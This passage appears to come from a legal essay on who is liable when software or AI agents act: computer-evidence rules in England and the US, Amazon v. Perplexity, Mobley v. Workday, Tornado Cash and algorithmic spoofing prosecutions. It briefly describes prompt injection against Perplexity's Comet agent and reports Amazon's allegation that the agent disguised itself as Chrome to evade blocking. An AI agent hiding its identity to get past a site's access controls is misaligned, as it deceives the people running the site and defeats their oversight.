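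The presumption covered only the computer's reliability, so the Post Office still had to prove dishonesty where the offence required it. But once a court accepted that money was missing, the subpostmaster who ran the branch was the obvious suspect. The user of an AI agent could become the obvious suspect in the same way if a company's log records that he approved a payment he never saw.

Reform has moved slowly. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption between January and April 2025. It proposed to cover software-generated evidence, including AI output, and to exclude material that a device merely records, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. In its press release, the ministry worried that requiring prosecutors to prove that every device worked could slow cases down. Computer Weekly reports that the judge in the Horizon civil case sees no simple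 replacement for the present rules.

In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill in the House of Lords that would have brought back section 69. She argued that its repeal had in effect reversed the burden of proof in some cases (speech reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). She withdrew the amendment and returned in March with a milder one. It would have abolished the presumption but still allowed computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. This addressed much of the concern about delay, because most computer evidence in most trials is uncontested. In the debate that Parallel Parliament records, Lord Arbuthnot added that France, Germany and India all demand more proof of reliability and that their criminal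 courts still function.

Baroness Chakrabarti also withdrew the March amendment, after meetings that gave Lord Arbuthnot the impression that the minister preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run their cases. He said this left in place the "absurdity" of treating computer evidence as reliable. Parliament has since passed the bill.

The rules have not yet filled the gap. In May 2026 the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026) had on its agenda a plan to encourage compliance with the existing conditions for admitting computer evidence. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), mostly in force from 5 October, did not change the part on hearsay. Better rules could make prosecutors disclose more about a system, and disclose it earlier, but they probably can't abolish the presumption. In the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's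 *Minutes* (2026) for June, the members agreed that their rules could not decide whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The presumption is also part of the common law.

Bringing back section 69 would not have fully solved the problem either. Before Horizon, in the 1990s, some branches used a program called Capture, and the Post Office prosecuted people over its figures while section 69 was still in force. The first of those cases has gone to the Court of Appeal. Flinders (2026) reports in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* that the Post Office was opposing the appeal in June 2026, although an influential group had told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that the Capture convictions were unsafe.

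### Proposed Rule 707

American federal courts screen expert witnesses under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The judge must find it more likely than not that the expert's knowledge will help the jury, that the opinion rests on sufficient facts or data, that the methods are reliable, and that the expert applied them reliably to the case. But Rule 702 is about witnesses, and it isn't obvious that it applies when a party offers a program's conclusions without calling an expert, as an agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) explains.

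Proposed Rule 707 would close that gap. UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* reproduces the draft, under which machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to pass the Rule 702 tests if the same evidence from a human witness would have to pass them. The output of basic scientific instruments would be exempt. If a prosecutor offered an AI program's analysis of an agent's records as evidence that the agent's operator had deliberately steered it towards a crime, the prosecutor would have to show that the program's method was reliable, as with an expert's analysis.

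The Justice Department objected that Rule 702 already covers AI evidence and that the new rule addressed a speculative future need (Williams, 2026, *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*). The American Bar Association also called the new rule redundant. Others thought the rule too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) complained that "machine-generated evidence", taken literally, would include a computer printout. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead (Law360, *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*).

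Roth also answered critics who feared that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert, saying that "the status quo already allows this". That seems right, and it also weakens the objection that the rule is redundant, because judges may apply Rule 702 to a program's conclusions by analogy but don't have to. Roth's wording also avoids most of the printout problem, since it is aimed at inferences rather than everything a computer prints.

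The proposal has stalled. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, public comment closed in February 2026, the advisory committee discussed the proposal in May, and in June the committee above it decided not to recommend action and sent the proposal back for revision and further study. The advisory committee planned a small conference on the draft for autumn 2026 (LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026)). In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

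Even if Rule 707 were in force, it would cover only some of the evidence against a program's maker or operator. It would probably not apply to a log entry showing that an agent sent a command at a certain time, because the entry is a record, not an opinion. The English proposals similarly distinguish what software generates from what a device records. An agent's summary of its own work is generated by software, and a court should be much more careful with it than with the underlying log.

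### What an investigator needs

The most urgent task is to preserve the logs, since companies often delete them on a schedule. A good log records and timestamps each instruction the software received, action it took and response it got. It can prove the act and show whether a person approved a step or was watching at the time. In the earlier example of the agent that bought a banned solvent, the log would show who had cancelled the previous month's order. Investigators should also get the seller's records of the purchase, because the paint company can't edit those.

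They also need the exact version of the software, which for an AI agent means the model as well as the code and tools around it. An expert can then run the same task many times and measure how often it fails. A failure in one run out of five suggests that ordinary testing would have caught the problem, which helps to prove negligence, while a failure in one run out of a million helps the defence. Comparing versions can show whether the maker introduced the fault in an update, or fixed it soon afterwards. A quick fix may mean that the maker's engineers already understood the fault.

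Instructions and settings are the best evidence of what people wanted. They include the user's request, the operator's standing instructions, spending limits, and any safeguard that somebody switched off. They can prove intent when someone explicitly requested the unlawful result, and they help distinguish the user's role from the operator's and the maker's. If the written instructions are missing or ambiguous, the person who received them may be able to explain what was requested, as the programmer did in the prosecution of the trader Michael Coscia.

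Warnings from before the incident, such as customer complaints, failed tests, bug reports or messages between engineers, matter most for recklessness. They can prove that someone knew of the risk, but only if the investigator can show who read them. An unread bug report is better evidence of negligence, at least if a careful company would have had someone reading such reports.

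## Deciding who performed the act: the user, the maker or nobody

Statutes mostly apply to a person who does something, such as entering a computer, turning down a job applicant or transmitting money. When a program does it, even a perfect log doesn't settle who legally performed the act. Courts have given three different answers since 2024. A US appeals court decided that an AI shopping assistant's visits to Amazon were probably the acts of the customers who used it. In a hiring case, a judge let a claim proceed on the theory that the software's maker screened the applicants. The third answer comes from cases about a cryptocurrency service that nobody can alter or switch off. One court held that its code was nobody's property, but a Dutch court and a New York jury each convicted one of its developers.

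### The user: Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, released a web browser called Comet in 2025. Like Google Chrome, it runs on the user's own computer, but it also contains an AI agent, the Assistant, that can find and buy things on request. Before the release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow the company's AI products in its store, and Amazon repeated this when the Assistant began shopping there.

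Browsers normally identify themselves to a website with a short line of text. According to Amazon's complaint, which Educated Guesswork quotes, the Assistant identified itself as Chrome and so passed for a human customer. Retail Insight Network also reports an allegation that Perplexity released new versions of Comet to avoid detection after Amazon noticed it in August 2025. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the identifying line to get around a block.

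In a letter of 31 October 2025 demanding that Perplexity stop, Amazon (2025) also cited reports that Comet was vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text hidden on a web page gives an agent new instructions. Amazon sued a few days later, arguing that a trespass is no less unlawful because it "involves code rather than a lockpick" (quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*, 2025). Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats bullying.

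Amazon relied on two laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and both prosecutors and private claimants can use it. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, lists what Amazon had to show:

1. Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer.
2. It did so without authorisation, or went beyond the authorisation it had.
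3. It obtained information by doing so.
4. The information came from a "protected computer", a term that covers any computer used in interstate commerce.
5. The access caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

The other law is California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). It punishes anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer, or *causes* someone or something else to access it. Amazon argued that a violation of this law was easier to prove, because it defines access more broadly and doesn't require the defendant to have obtained information.

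The dispute over access depended on how the Assistant works. When a user asks for an item, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The user's browser then requests the next page from Amazon, and Amazon sends it to the user's computer. The judges found the clearest account of this in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which EFF, a digital rights group, filed with the browser maker Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity. According to the brief, Perplexity's servers never directly access Amazon's.

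On 9 March 2026 the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, though she had earlier indicated that it was a close call. She found that Perplexity needed Amazon's authorisation and that the customers' permission was not enough, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Her order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the password-protected parts of Amazon's store. Perplexity also had to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained that way and certify that it had complied, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*.

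The order never took effect. The Ninth Circuit put it on hold a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), and vacated it on 4 August.

#### How the court reasoned

The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. The Ninth Circuit read "whoever" to mean a person, which includes a company. It cited a definition from the firearms chapter of the federal criminal code, but the general federal definition is much the same. The court reasoned that the Assistant, however advanced, was a tool and so could not be the one that accessed Amazon. Amazon had not sued the Assistant, and this part of the reasoning doesn't clear Perplexity.

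The judges therefore had to decide whether Perplexity used the tool to gain access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court had described access as entering a computer system or a part of it, such as a folder or a database. The Ninth Circuit concluded that the user entered Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but that alone did not amount to entry.

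The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve a real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, but its words have the same meaning in civil cases, so Perplexity benefited from the rule although nobody had prosecuted it. The court further reasoned that if Perplexity was breaking into Amazon, a customer who asked the Assistant to shop there might be guilty of aiding the break-in, and it thought Congress was unlikely to have wanted that.

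The state claim failed for the same reason as the federal one. The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon said the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, but the judges considered this harm too abstract. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website.

Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), from the same appeals court. Power ran a website that gathered people's contacts from several social networks on one page. In a promotion, it rewarded users for inviting friends and caused messages to be sent to those friends within Facebook. Facebook told Power to stop, Power carried on, and the court held it liable under the CFAA. The users had agreed to the promotion, much as Comet's users ask the Assistant to shop.

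The Ninth Circuit answered in 2026 that the earlier judges had only assumed that Power accessed Facebook. They had focused on whether the access was authorised, and their description implied that Power itself had reached Facebook's servers. Most CFAA disputes since then had also been about authorisation. Ropes & Gray gives the example of *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, in which the Ninth Circuit held that collecting data from public web pages is not access "without authorization".

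The court also declined to rely on Perplexity's best precedent, a trial court's decision in *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022). BrandTotal's browser extension passively recorded what Facebook had already sent to its users, whereas the Assistant appeared to do more.

#### Amazon's case against the ruling

Amazon argued that Perplexity performed the Assistant's autonomous actions because Perplexity's servers directed them. This argument is stronger than the court's brief answer suggests, since the servers determined how to navigate the store once the customer had set the goal. At the June hearing, according to Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then goes in. He later joined the decision against Amazon.

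The court treated the access as the act of either the user or Perplexity, but nothing in the CFAA obviously limits an act of access to one person. Two people can commit a burglary together, even if one only directs the other by telephone. The rule of lenity is probably the best justification for the ruling, because a company shouldn't have to guess whether sending instructions to a customer's browser is a federal crime.

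The court's reasoning on the CDAFA is harder to defend. Even if only the user accessed Amazon, Perplexity's instructions arguably caused some of that access. The court replied that the focus is still on the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, but that doesn't explain why Perplexity can't be the person who caused it.

The ruling may also give technical design too much weight. Comet requests Amazon's pages from the user's laptop. An agent whose browser runs on its maker's servers could make the same purchase for the same customer, but the maker's computers would then contact Amazon directly. Perplexity would have had an even weaker defense for an earlier tool, "Buy with Pro". Retail Insight Network reports Amazon's allegation that from November 2024 the tool placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, which would arguably make the company the user as well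 as the maker.

The ruling also has defenders. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the two laws, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. The internet lawyer Kieran McCarthy (2026) says in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the court replaced a bad precedent with a better one.

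Eric Goldman, a law professor who added his own comments to McCarthy's post, is less sure. He expects courts to examine closely what each provider does to help its users. He thinks a provider becomes the one who acts once it crosses an "undefined and currently invisible line", and that finding this line will produce inconsistent rulings and high legal costs. He also asks what happens to the users, since Amazon might sue them if they are the ones who access its site. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

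#### What remains open

The court did not decide whether the access was authorised or whether Amazon's losses counted. It said that Perplexity might be liable on different facts, if it controlled the Assistant in a way that let Perplexity itself gain entry to Amazon's servers, and it expressed no view on other claims. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) warns companies not to read the decision too broadly, since claims in contract, tort and intellectual property remain. The reasoning also depends on attributing the access to a user, so it offers a maker much less protection when no user asked for the access, as in the intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

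Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider. According to MLex (2026), it argued that the panel had failed to defer to the trial judge's findings of fact and had refused to apply an earlier Ninth Circuit decision. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* quotes Amazon's complaint that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents". The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

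Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon relies in it on contract law rather than hacking law, and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the alleged falsehood concerns how the Assistant reaches Amazon, it could also reopen the question of access, because the Ninth Circuit limited its holding to the facts then before it.

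### The maker: Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to receive and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a disabled Black man in his forties, sued the company in February 2023 after employers that used its software repeatedly rejected him. He claims its AI screening has a *disparate impact*, meaning it disadvantages applicants of a particular race or age, or with a disability. This kind of claim doesn't require him to prove a discriminatory motive, which would be very hard to do when a program did the screening.

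The federal discrimination laws Mobley relied on apply mainly to employers, and Workday was not his prospective employer. He made two arguments that the laws still covered Workday. One was that Workday was an employment agency. Judge Rita Lin rejected that argument in July 2024 because nothing showed that Workday recruited candidates for employers, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026).

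The other theory was that Workday, the company rather than its software, was the employers' legal agent. Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* explains that the statutes define an employer to include its agents, so an agent can itself be liable. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws, had also argued that they apply to software vendors (Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) lists commentary on its position).

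Judge Lin accepted the agency theory because it was plausible that employers had delegated a traditional part of hiring to Workday, deciding which candidates to reject and which to advance. An employer can also use a spreadsheet or an email program to reject people, she reasoned, but those only carry out criteria that the employer has set, whereas Workday's software allegedly took part in the decision. She also saw no good reason to treat delegating screening to software differently from delegating it to people.

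The judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss and therefore had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true. No court has found that Workday's software discriminates, and Workday says that the lawsuit has no merit.

The case nevertheless grew on 16 May 2025, when Judge Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants can join. It covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020, a group that may number in the millions, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). The judge reasoned that she could decide for all of them together whether the system disproportionately affects older applicants (Holland & Knight, 2025). Wiggins Childs' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a press release from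 the plaintiffs' lawyers, gives 7 March 2026 as the deadline to join.

In January 2026 Workday also argued against the age claim on the ground that the federal age discrimination law protects employees, but not job applicants, from disparate impact. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have read the law that way, although the California trial court ruled the opposite way in 2017. The same objection would apply if a human recruiter had screened the applicants, so it could end the age claim without any ruling on who did the screening.

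The plaintiffs filed a third amended complaint on 27 March (cited in Chang, *Algorithm as Agent*, 2026). In June, Judge Lin ruled on another motion to dismiss, in which Workday argued that California's discrimination laws do not protect people outside the state who apply for jobs elsewhere. *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (People of Color in Tech, 2026) reports that she let the claims proceed because Workday could be liable for what it did at its Californian headquarters. That makes the maker's own conduct more important, since the employer and the applicant may both be in other states. Duane Morris stresses that this was not a final ruling on the merits either.

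Differences between the statutes help reconcile the results in *Amazon* and *Mobley*. The discrimination statutes expressly mention agents, while the relevant part of the CFAA refers only to whoever accesses a computer. The CFAA is also a criminal law, so courts must read it narrowly when it is ambiguous.

The facts of the Workday and Perplexity cases differ less than the statutes do. Workday's customers allegedly delegated a judgement about people, while a Comet user typically delegates an errand. But a user who tells the Assistant to find the best kettle also delegates a judgement. Under a statute that covered agents, Amazon could use Judge Lin's reasoning to argue that Perplexity was the shopper's agent.

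### Nobody, or the developers after all: Tornado Cash

Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* (2026) describes Tornado Cash as a decentralised mixing service that anonymises cryptocurrency transactions. It runs on Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared record that many independent computers maintain). Its core is a set of *smart contracts*, which are programs stored on the blockchain that run automatically whenever someone sends them a valid transaction.

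A Tornado Cash user deposits a fixed amount of cryptocurrency into a pool and keeps a secret code. To withdraw the same amount to a new address later, the user submits a mathematical proof that one of the deposits is theirs, without revealing which. An observer can see every deposit and withdrawal but can't easily match them.

Tornado Cash's developers could at first change its contracts, but in 2020 they permanently gave up that power over the pools. Since then nobody has been able to alter those contracts, remove them from the blockchain or stop a particular person from using them. That suited both people who wanted financial privacy and thieves, including hackers working for North Korea. In August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash under sanctions, which made it illegal for Americans to use.

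Six users challenged the sanctions in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The law behind the sanctions lets the government block *property* in which a foreign person has an interest. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled that the unchangeable contracts were not property. Property has to be something a person can own, and an owner can normally keep other people out. Nobody could keep anyone out of these contracts, and even the sanctions could not stop North Korean hackers from using them. The court also rejected the government's alternative arguments that the code was a contract or a service. It accepted that the code could help criminals but said updating the law was up to Congress. The Treasury lifted all the Tornado Cash sanctions in March 2025.

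The Fifth Circuit decided only what the Treasury could put under sanctions, not whether the people who wrote and released the code had committed a crime. Its reasoning about ownership is hard to apply to that second question, because a person can be guilty of releasing something he no longer owns, such as poison poured into a river.

A Dutch court in 's-Hertogenbosch had already convicted one of the developers, Alexey Pertsev, of laundering about $1.2 billion and sentenced him in May 2024 to five years and four months in prison. He argued that the software ran by itself and that he had no influence over what users did with it. The judges answered that the makers had designed Tornado Cash to work as it did and had released it without effective barriers against criminal use. On this view, the makers had chosen to have the software run automatically, so its automatic operation could not excuse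 them. Pertsev appealed, and in February 2025 he left custody under electronic monitoring while the appeal was pending.

American prosecutors charged another co-founder, Roman Storm, with three conspiracies: to launder money, to violate sanctions, and to operate a business that transmitted money he knew came from crime. After a four-week trial in New York, a jury convicted him in August 2025 on the money transmitting charge but could not agree on the other two. The IRS's *Founder of Tornado Cash crypto mixing service convicted* (2025) puts the criminal money involved at more than $1 billion.

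Storm says that he never held or controlled anyone's money. Prosecutors responded by looking beyond the contracts to the business around them. The founders ran, and could change, the website through which most people used Tornado Cash. The website's importance was still in dispute in April 2026, at a hearing on Storm's request for an acquittal. Protos' *Judge can’t decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* reports that the head of the DeFi Education Fund, a group that supports Storm, complained afterwards of "misrepresentations about how a UI [user interface, here the website] functions". Storm looks more like Perplexity if the website was only a convenient way to send instructions to a program outside anyone's control, and more like the owner of a shop if the website and the contracts were one service.

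Judge Katherine Polk Failla had not ruled on Storm's request for acquittal by late August 2026. Prosecutors want to retry him on the two undecided charges. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that Failla moved the retrial to 26 April 2027 because the request was still pending.

The DeFi Education Fund has warned that if Storm's conviction stands, the government could prosecute any developer whose code other people misuse. Crypto Valley Journal also reports that a bipartisan bill from February 2026 would protect developers from such prosecutions. The fund's warning seems overstated, because the jury convicted Storm on a charge that requires knowing the money came from crime, and most developers never learn anything so specific about their users. But the developer of a popular privacy tool will eventually hear that criminals use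 it, and it is unclear how much the developer must know before continuing to work on it becomes a crime.

Prosecutors have an easier time when the operator of a mixer handles the money himself. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who operated the mixer Bitcoin Fog. The court considered whether Washington was the right venue and whether the forensic evidence reliably linked him to the service. Once prosecutors had proved that he ran it, he had little basis for arguing that the software had acted alone.

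### Control, benefit and the power to stop

Control is the test closest to what the courts have used, but control over a program usually has several layers. A Comet user decides what to buy and can close the browser, while Perplexity's servers decide how to navigate. Some of Workday's customers could switch its AI features on or off, according to Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, but Workday built those features. The plaintiffs blame both the employers' biases and flawed training data. Nobody controlled Tornado Cash's pools after 2020, but the founders still controlled the website. A court can reach almost any answer by choosing which layer matters. The Ninth Circuit looked at whose computer contacted Amazon, and Judge Lin looked at who took part in the decision.

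Asking who benefited helps less, because the user and the maker usually both did. Comet's users get their shopping done, and Perplexity gets a more attractive browser. Employers who use Workday's software save time, and Workday earns fees. Benefit may be better evidence of what someone knew or wanted than of whose act it was. If a developer's income grew with the amount of stolen money passing through his service, a jury might well doubt that he never noticed it.

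A test based on who could have stopped the program points most clearly to the makers. Perplexity could have kept the Assistant out of Amazon's store for every user at once, and Amazon had asked it to. Only Workday can correct a biased feature for everybody, while an employer can switch it off just for its own applicants. Under this test, Amazon would have had a much better case, and Mobley's theory would be stronger too.

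Sometimes the victim can also stop the program. In September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from it. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, describes the block as part of a wider fight over who will control online shopping. But a website can block only the agents it recognises, so it matters a great deal whether Perplexity disguised the Assistant. A rule requiring agents to identify themselves would let website owners protect themselves without proving that anyone had hacked them.

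There are good reasons not to use the power to stop a program as the only test. A maker can withdraw almost any product, so the test would hold makers responsible for nearly everything their users do. It would also reward developers for giving up that power. After 2020, Tornado Cash's founders could truthfully say that they could no longer stop the pools. The Dutch judges avoided rewarding this by looking at what the developers had chosen to build and release. But a court that takes this approach has to work out what the developers knew when they made those choices, perhaps years before anyone misused the program.

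## Proving intent from the design of a trading program

A trading program can place orders faster than anyone could approve them, so its owner can truthfully say he never decided to place any particular one. Prosecutors have therefore examined his earlier decision about what the program should do. This has worked best against *spoofing*, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone fills them, in order to mislead other traders. A trader who wants spoofing software usually has to explain to a programmer what it should do, and the explanation can end up in an email or in the programmer's testimony.

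### How a fake order moves a price

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of the offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. Traders can see how many contracts others want to trade at each price, but not who the others are. Suppose the book for a futures contract (an agreement to trade something later at a price set today) looks like this:

| Price | Contracts that buyers want | Contracts on sale | Contracts on sale after the fake order |
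|---|---|---|---|
| $103 | – | 40 | 440 |
| $102 | – | 60 | 60 |
| $101 | – | 50 | 50 |
| $100 | 50 | – | – |
| $99 | 60 | – | – |
| $98 | 40 | – | – |

Anyone who wants to buy at once must pay $101. A trader who wants to pay less places an order to sell 400 contracts at $103. Nobody will accept it while cheaper contracts are available, but everybody can see it, and there now appear to be 550 contracts for sale and buyers for only 150. Many traders take such an imbalance as a sign that the price is about to drop, and many automated systems look for it, according to the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) filed by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets. Buyers withdraw, sellers cut their prices, and soon somebody offers contracts at $99. The trader buys ten and cancels the order for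 400. She can then place a fake order to buy 400 contracts well below the market price, which can push the price up, and sell her ten at $102. That earns her $30, perhaps within a second, and a program can repeat the process thousands of times.

She risks a real buyer taking the 400 contracts. If the price then rose by a dollar, she would lose $400. A spoofer therefore needs orders that are big enough to alarm other traders but that almost nobody can fill. Honest traders rarely want such orders, so software that produces them is good evidence against its owner.

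Cancelling an order is legal in itself, and fast traders cancel most of theirs, often because the price has moved and the order no longer makes sense. Congress banned spoofing by name in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, effective July 2011, and defined it as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel. The prosecutor therefore has to show that the trader intended to cancel when placing the order and didn't simply change his mind later.

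### Michael Coscia's decoys

Michael Coscia, an experienced futures trader, hired a programmer named Jeremiah Park to write two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader. He began using them in August 2011, only weeks after the ban took effect, and continued for about ten weeks. According to Judge Ripple's opinion in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), each program placed a small order that Coscia wanted to trade on one side of the market and large orders on the other. The large orders moved the price towards the small one. Once the small order had traded, the program cancelled the large ones and repeated the process in the opposite direction. One cycle in copper futures took about two-thirds of a second. The programs placed more than 450,000 large orders and earned Coscia about $1.4 million.

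The programs cancelled a large order when a set time had passed, usually some milliseconds, when the small order had traded completely, or when another trader filled part of a large order. The last rule was probably the most damaging to the defence. A trader who wants to buy 100 contracts is normally glad when somebody sells him the first five. A defence lawyer could answer that it is sensible to withdraw after a partial fill because it sometimes means a better-informed trader is on the other side. But that doesn't explain why the programs also cancelled the large orders as soon as a small order in the opposite direction had traded completely.

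The code showed when the programs cancelled orders, and Park could tell the jury why Coscia wanted them to. He testified that Coscia had asked for large orders that would work "like a decoy" and pump the market, which made innocent explanations less plausible.

The trading records matched this account. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where Coscia did much of his trading, about 36% of his small orders traded but only 0.08% of his large ones did. On a second exchange, fewer than 1% of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of the large orders from other high-frequency traders. The second comparison answers the objection that all high-frequency traders cancel constantly, because the others usually left their large orders open longer than he did.

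In November 2015 a jury convicted Coscia on six counts of spoofing and six of commodities fraud. The judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

Coscia argued on appeal that the ban was unconstitutionally vague. A criminal law must tell people what it forbids and must not let prosecutors pick defendants at will, and he said that a ban on orders a trader means to cancel could cover almost any high-frequency trader. He pointed to ordinary orders with a built-in cancellation rule, such as a fill-or-kill order, which the exchange cancels unless it is filled immediately and in full. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Chicago, rejected the argument in August 2017. It held that the statute itself clearly defined what it banned and that the intent requirement kept prosecutors from charging whomever they liked. A trader who places a fill-or-kill order wants it to trade, and its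 cancellation depends on later events, whereas Coscia never wanted his large orders to trade.

He also argued that his orders could not be fraudulent because they were real. Anyone fast enough could have accepted one, and a few traders did. The court held that a jury could find from the programs' design, Park's testimony and the trading records that Coscia intended to cancel the large orders from the start and used them to create a false impression of supply and demand. That seems right, since the orders misled other traders about what he wanted to buy or sell. But it means that two traders could place identical orders and only one would be guilty, if only one intended to cancel. Coscia took both arguments to the Supreme Court, which declined to hear the case on 14 May 2018 (SCOTUSblog, *Coscia v. United States*).

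A comment on JD Supra calls the Seventh Circuit's decision a big win for the government, but notes that the decision gives little guidance on traders with unusual strategies whose programs have a less obvious purpose.

### The Flash Crash and Navinder Sarao

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, was already down more than 300 points when it fell another 600 in five minutes, according to the criminal complaint against the British trader Navinder Sarao (reproduced in BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case*, 2015). The fall briefly erased about $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney (2010). Shares in the consulting firm Accenture went from almost $40 to one cent and back within four minutes. Most prices had recovered by about three o'clock in New York.

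The CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, published a joint report that autumn. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length. Traders were already nervous when, at 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a future on the S&P 500, a broad index of American shares. The group used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". The program therefore sold faster when trading was heavy, even though much of that trading came from other firms trying to sell contracts they had just bought.

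By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and less than 1% of the morning's buying interest remained. The exchange's safety system then paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and when trading resumed the price stopped falling. Individual shares took longer to settle. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below the shares' 2:40 prices.

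The joint report didn't mention Sarao, who traded from his home in Hounslow, west London. He had been using an ordinary trading platform, but in June 2009 he emailed his broker to ask for help programming a "cancel if close" function, according to the CFTC. The phrase describes an order that is cancelled whenever it gets close to trading, so the email gave prosecutors very clear evidence of intent.

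The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016) describes two automated techniques. In the first, dynamic layering, Sarao's program typically placed five large sell orders at successive prices above the best offer. When the market moved, the program shifted all five, usually within half a second, so that they stayed visible but were unlikely to be filled. Sarao turned the technique on about 3,650 times between 2009 and 2014.

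The second technique exploited the exchange's rule that orders at the same price trade in order of arrival. Whenever another trader joined the line behind one of Sarao's orders, the program added one contract to his order, which made the exchange move it to the back of the line. Sarao could then show a large order at or near the best price with little risk that anyone would fill it. A trader who wants an order filled normally wants it at the front, so this function, like Coscia's rule on partial fills, was useful mainly to someone who didn't want the order to trade.

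Sarao also spoofed by hand, and in 2014 he misled the British financial regulator about the software. He said he "rarely" placed orders that moved with the market, but his program had generated nearly 20,000 of them.

Prosecutors charged him with 22 counts, and in November 2016 he pleaded guilty to one of wire fraud and one of spoofing. The spoofing count concerned five sell orders from March 2014, totaling about $140 million. It could not have covered the day of the crash because the ban on spoofing had not yet taken effect. The fraud count covered the longer scheme, including that day. He agreed to forfeit $12,871,587.26, his gains from the four techniques in the plea. In the parallel civil case, a judge ordered him to pay the same sum in disgorgement, plus a penalty of about $25.7 million, and permanently banned him from trading, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders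 U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016).

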